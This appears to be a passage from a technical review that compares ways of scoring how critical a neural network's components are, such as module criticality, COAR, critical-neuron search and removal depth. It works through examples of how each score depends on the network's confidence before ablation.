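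Chatterji and colleagues mainly wanted to predict which networks generalise well, meaning that their test error is close to their training error. They summed the module scores in each of nine networks and compared the networks' ranking by this sum with their ranking by the measured gap between test and training error. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.55 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The best of the older measures reached 0.42 on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on CIFAR-100.

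On CIFAR-10, a tau of 0.55 means that 28 of the 36 pairs were in the right order. Fourteen of the pairs are easy to order because they compare a convolutional network with one of two fully connected networks that generalised far worse. Among the seven convolutional networks, tau is only 0.33 (calculated from the published scores). The test also uses a sum over modules, so it doesn't show that the score ranks the modules within a network correctly.

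The training error in the formula counts misclassified images, so clean margins still matter. If two networks responded identically to the same movement of a module, the module in a network with margins twice as wide could move further back before the error reached $\varepsilon$. All modules in one network share the same training margins, so this mainly affects comparisons between networks.

#### Translation models

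In *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, Wang and Tu (2020) adapted the score to machine translation. Their standard model had 30 components, each an attention or feed-forward block. They dropped the distance and the noise, and defined criticality as the smallest $\alpha$ at which the model lost less than 0.5 points of BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. They compared this score with the loss of BLEU after zero ablation.

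The two scores mostly agreed. Self-attention in the decoder, the half of the model that writes the translation, was least important, and the decoder's feed-forward blocks were most important. The scores differed mainly on the lowest of these feed-forward blocks. Removing them did a lot of harm, but their criticality was low because performance recovered once the weights had moved a short way from their initial values towards their trained ones. The model therefore needed only part of what these blocks had learned.

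BLEU compares the words that the model outputs, so altering a component can make those words much less probable without affecting either score. Both scores also apply only to the model as trained. Ablating three or four unimportant components together did no harm, but ablating more did. When Wang and Tu trained a new English-German model without seven of these components, it scored 27.60 BLEU, compared with 27.56 for the full model. A network may therefore need a component only because of how it was trained.

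### Comparing the probabilities before and after a reset

In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) went back to resetting whole layers but no longer measured accuracy. They wanted a score that needs no labels and also reflects changes from one wrong answer to another and changes in the predicted probabilities.

They treated the probabilities before and after a reset, $p$ and $q$, as two arrows and measured how far apart they point. They describe this as an angle, but the score they average over images is the cosine distance,

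$$1 - \cos\theta = 1 - \frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\|p\|\,\|q\|}.$$

It is 0 when the probabilities are unchanged and 1 when they have no class in common.

In the two-class examples from the second section, ablating component C lowers the probability of a confident prediction from 0.993 to 0.731 without flipping it. The sum of products is $0.993 \times 0.731 + 0.007 \times 0.269 = 0.728$, and the arrows have lengths 0.993 and 0.779. The cosine is therefore 0.941, the angle 19.8° and the distance 0.059. Ablating component D lowers the top probability in a near tie from 0.550 to 0.475, which flips the prediction, but the arrows are only 8.6° apart. The table adds two cases in which the margin falls by exactly 1.

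| Clean margin → new margin | Winner's probability | Flip | Angle | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 → 1 (component C) | 0.993 → 0.731 | no | 19.8° | 0.059 |
| 0.2 → −0.1 (component D) | 0.550 → 0.475 | yes | 8.6° | 0.011 |
| 5 → 4 | 0.993 → 0.982 | no | 0.7° | 0.00007 |
| 0.5 → −0.5 | 0.622 → 0.378 | yes | 27.5° | 0.113 |

Unlike a flip count, the score ranks C above D, but it still depends heavily on clean confidence. A margin loss of 1 produces a distance about 1,700 times as large when the margin starts at 0.5 as when it starts at 5, while the drop in probability is only about 20 times as large. Cosine distance exaggerates the difference because, for small angles, it grows with the square of the angle.

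For severe damage, the dependence can reverse. Suppose a reset makes a network with 1,000 classes assign them all equal probability. The distance is 0.97 if the clean prediction put all its probability on one class, but only 0.68 if it spread the probability evenly over 100 classes.

Gavrikov and colleagues applied the score to 50 ResNet-50 models trained on essentially the same images but with different methods. They gave each layer fresh random weights three times and tested the models on 10,000 images. No layer was unimportant in every model. One layer had an average criticality of 36% across the models but 95% in a model trained with PixMix, which alters the training images. The first convolution and the final classification layer were always critical.

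Training on adversarial images raised the average criticality, and stronger attacks raised it more. Gavrikov and colleagues suggest that these networks use more of their capacity, but they also cite evidence that adversarial training makes a network's confidence more realistic. If the adversarially trained networks were less confident to begin with, the same change in the logits could have produced a larger distance. Comparing margin losses, or sorting the images by clean confidence, would help separate the two explanations.

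### Predicting the effect of many ablations

The scores so far disturb one component at a time. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, instead ablate many at once and work out each one's contribution statistically. They call the method COAR, short for component attribution via regression. For a given image, it works as follows:

1. Choose a random 5% or 10% of the components, set their weights to zero and record the network's output.
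2. Repeat this for many different random choices.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from the components that were kept.

If $C'$ is the set of ablated components, the fitted model is

$$f(C') \approx b + \sum_{i \notin C'} w_i ,$$

where $w_i$ is the estimated contribution of component $i$ to this prediction and $b$ is a constant.

For classifiers, the output $f$ is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. Shah and colleagues point out that its sign indicates whether the answer is correct. When the intact network is right, its value of $f$ equals the clean margin. A yes-or-no record of correctness would work badly because an image with a wide margin may be classified correctly in every ablated run, and the regression would then give every component a contribution of zero.

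This choice separates the intact network's margin from each component's contribution, which a flip count combines. If a correct answer has a margin of 0.5 and two components contribute 0.4 and 0.3, the linear model predicts that ablating either one leaves the answer correct and that ablating both changes it. The intact network's confidence affects whether an ablation flips the answer but doesn't directly determine the scores. The scores still depend on the scale of the logits and on which wrong class has the highest logit in each run.

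Shah and colleagues tested the fitted models on random ablations that they had not used for fitting. In a ResNet-50 with 22,720 convolutional filters, the predicted and actual margins had an average correlation of 0.65. Predictions made by adding up the effects of ablating each filter alone had an average correlation of 0.34. Based on the squared correlations, linear predictions account for about 42% and 12% of the variation, respectively. The test favours COAR because it removes 1,136 filters at a time, as the fitting runs did. The individual effects could still be accurate for removing one filter from an otherwise intact network.

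They also used the scores to change predictions deliberately. Ablating eight filters lowered accuracy on images of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving overall accuracy. Ablating three filters made the network correctly classify an image of a ballpoint pen that it had classified as a keyboard. They ranked the filters by margins and used prediction flips as the final check.

#### What random subsets do about backups

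Ablating other components at random exposes only a few backups. In the invented model from the section on self-repair, ablating the primary head lowers the margin by 0.7 if the backup is present and by 2.5 if it is not. If 5% of components are ablated at random, the regression would give the primary head a contribution of about $0.95 \times 0.7 + 0.05 \times 2.5 = 0.79$, which is slightly more than the 0.7 from single ablation but far below the head's direct contribution of 2.5.

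COAR's scores are also affected by its choice of substitute value. Shah and colleagues note that setting weights to zero shifts the network's activations instead of cleanly removing a component, so the scores predict the effect of that shift. Optimal ablation could reduce the problem, though a constant chosen for one missing component might not suit a network missing a thousand others.

### Small sets of neurons that fail together

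A linear model can also miss a set of components if great damage occurs only when all of them are removed together. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched for such sets in 21 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

They added random noise to the model's internal representation of a 30-token text, repeated this 100 times, and ranked every neuron by how much its output changed on average. Then they set the neurons' outputs to zero in that order, one more at each step, until the perplexity had risen tenfold. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives to the actual next token, so a tenfold rise means that the average log-probability fell by 2.3 nats.

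Removing between 3 and 45 critical neurons reduced the scores of each of three models with about 70 billion parameters to zero on seven benchmarks. The largest rise in perplexity, up to 20 orders of magnitude, occurred in the much smaller Gemma-7B, although the paper's summary mentions it alongside a 72-billion-parameter model. In that larger model, removing three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.2 to about 22,400, which is still a complete breakdown.

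Qin and colleagues illustrate the breakdown with the question "What is the capital of France?" With one critical neuron removed, a 70-billion-parameter model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.738. With two removed, the probability was 0.457 and "Paris" still ranked first. Removing the third reduced the probability to 0.000005 and put "Paris" in 30,698th place.

A flip count would show no effect until the third removal. The breakdown was also sudden on a graded scale, where "Paris" lost about 0.5 nats at the second removal and 11.4 at the third. The graded scale matters because any measure with a threshold can make a gradual decline look sudden.

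Qin and colleagues also tested every combination of four critical neurons in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters:

| Neurons removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | at most 18.5 |
| Any two | at most 19.7 |
| Any three | at most 24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

No score that ablates one neuron at a time could predict the effect of removing all four together, whether it counted flips or measured margins. The four single removals increased the average loss by a total of about 0.09 nats per token, but removing all four increased it by 11.4. Ablating random subsets would not help much either, because if each run removed 5% of the neurons, all four would be missing in only about one run in 160,000.

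The combinations show that no smaller part of this set causes the collapse, but a smaller set of other neurons might. The search only tries sets from the top of its ranking, which measures how neurons respond to noise in the input, not how they affect the output. The size of the set also depends on the stopping rule. In one model with 32 billion parameters, removing 45 neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.4 to only 101, not far beyond the tenfold limit.

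The undamaged model's confidence matters little when damage makes the model collapse completely. When the damage is milder, this confidence affects perplexity through the logarithm of each token's probability. A token that the model predicted with near certainty can lose 20 nats and dominate the average, while a token that already had a low probability loses fewer nats before it becomes as improbable as a random token.

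### When gradients and ablations disagree

All these searches need many runs. Computing gradients takes much less computation, because a single backward pass through the network gives the effect of a tiny change in each weight on the loss. People who compress networks often treat components with small gradients as unimportant.

In *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, Ye (2026) compared gradient size with the effect of ablation in small networks, similar in style to language models, that learned to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each network had 16 attention heads and 4 feed-forward blocks, for a total of 20 components. Ye trained the networks on lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on longer ones. The ablation score was how much mean ablation reduced the share of lists that the network got completely right.

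On reversal, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.73 over ten training runs. On sorting, the average was 0.32, and individual runs ranged from −0.11 to 0.73. In the run with the negative correlation, removing two components with large gradients raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.5%. Removing two whose gradients were small relative to their importance lowered accuracy to 33.0%, but this result is partly circular because Ye had selected them for having large ablation effects relative to their gradients.

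The disagreement could have several causes, and the experiment doesn't separate them. A gradient describes a tiny change in the weights, while ablation makes a large change in the output. The loss also changes continuously, whereas an answer counts as correct only if every number is right. Ablating one component could lower the probability of many correct numbers without changing any answer, while ablating another could do less damage overall and still flip one number in each list.

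Clean confidence also affects gradients directly. With two classes, lowering the correct class's margin by a tiny amount raises the loss by $1-p$ times that amount, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. This factor is 0.45 at a margin of 0.2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. A component can therefore have a small gradient because the network is already confident on the inputs where the component matters, and its effect on those inputs is also least likely to show up in a flip count.

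Ye's networks are tiny, and the correlations may differ in larger ones. Gradients may still work as a first filter, since they gave the best of the quick estimates in Mahmoud and colleagues' fault-injection study.

### How much must go before the prediction flips

A researcher can also keep removing components until the top-1 prediction changes. The number of removals, called the removal depth, describes how widely the prediction's support is spread across components. Oskin measured it in a language model. Removal depth distinguishes a prediction that survives 2 removals from one that survives 200, which a single ablation cannot do.

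Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates*, combine the depth at which the prediction flips with the margin during the removals. They remove evidence from the input and leave the model's components intact. Their models classify table rows, such as credit records, and the evidence is a group of related columns, which they remove by replacing its values with neutral ones from the training data. They rank the groups by how much removing each one alone lowers the clean margin, then remove them cumulatively in that order. The flip budget is the number of removals at which the prediction first changes.

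They also compute the average share of the margin that has been lost. If $m$ is the clean margin and $m_k$ the original winner's lead after $k$ removals, then with up to $K$ removals this margin-collapse area is

$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{m-m_k}{|m|}\right).$$

Suppose three successive removals bring the total drop in the lead to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the clean margin is 0.5, the drops as shares of that margin, starting before any removal, are 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2. Their average gives an area of 0.5, and the prediction flips at the third removal. If the clean margin is 5, the same drops give an area of 0.05 and no flip. Because the area is divided by the margin, it describes well how close a prediction has come to failing, but it is a poor measure of how much the removed evidence contributed. The flip budget depends on the clean margin for the same reason.

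Cenacchi and colleagues tested whether their scores could find brittle predictions among those with at least 90% confidence. They called a prediction brittle if random masking, dropout or noise flipped it or removed at least half its margin. Across seven datasets, clean confidence identified these cases with an AUC of 0.434, worse than chance, and the margin-collapse area reached only 0.590. The AUC was 0.915 for a combined score that adds the flip budget and the mildest partial degradation of the evidence that caused a flip.

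The two added parts, the flip budget and the area, both measure when a flip happens, so flips can carry useful information that the average margin loss misses. The comparison somewhat favours these parts because a flip was also one of the two signs of brittleness, though the disturbances used to define brittleness differed from the deterministic removals used to compute the two parts.

#### From input evidence to components

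The same formulas would work if a researcher ablated attention heads or filters instead of removing column groups. But the depth describes a prediction, so to rank components, the researcher would also have to record which ones were removed before the flip, or how much the depth changes when one component is missing from the start.

The removal order also matters. Cenacchi and colleagues don't claim that their path finds the smallest set of components that causes a flip. If two components can each compensate for the loss of the other, both would come late in the ranking, even if removing just those two would flip the prediction. Testing every set would avoid this, but 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three.

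### The scores side by side

The costs below don't include training the network. A pass is one run of the network on one input.

| Score | What changes | Outcome measured | Dependence on clean confidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer reset | One layer returns to initial or fresh random weights | Test error | High for mild damage, low when accuracy falls to chance | One test run per layer; restoring initial weights requires a saved copy |
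| Module criticality | One module moves towards its initial weights, with added noise | Distance and noise tolerated before training error reaches a limit | Yes, because wide training margins allow more movement | Many training-set runs per module, and the initial weights |
| Translation criticality | One component moves towards its initial weights | Smallest $\alpha$ that keeps the BLEU loss under 0.5 | Yes, because only changed words count | Several test translations per component, and the initial weights |
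| Cosine distance | One layer receives fresh random weights | Change in direction of the probability vector | Very high for small changes; can reverse for severe ones | Three test runs per layer in the 2024 study; no labels |
| COAR | Random sets of components have their weights set to zero | Contribution to the correct class's margin | No direct threshold effect, but depends on logit scale and the strongest competitor | 50,000 to 200,000 ablated networks, each run on every input studied |
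| Critical-neuron search | Neurons are set to zero cumulatively | Number needed for a tenfold rise in perplexity | Low for complete collapse, higher for mild damage | 100 noisy passes, then one pass per added neuron |
| Gradient size | Nothing | Sensitivity of the loss to tiny weight changes | High, because gradients shrink on confident correct answers | Forward and backward passes on a sample, for all components at once |
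| Removal depth | Components or input evidence are removed cumulatively | Number of removals before a flip | High, because a wider margin takes more loss to overcome | For each input, one pass per candidate to rank them, then one per step |
| Margin-collapse area | The same cumulative removals | Average share of the clean margin lost | High, because the loss is divided by the clean margin | No extra passes beyond removal depth if it continues to the same limit |
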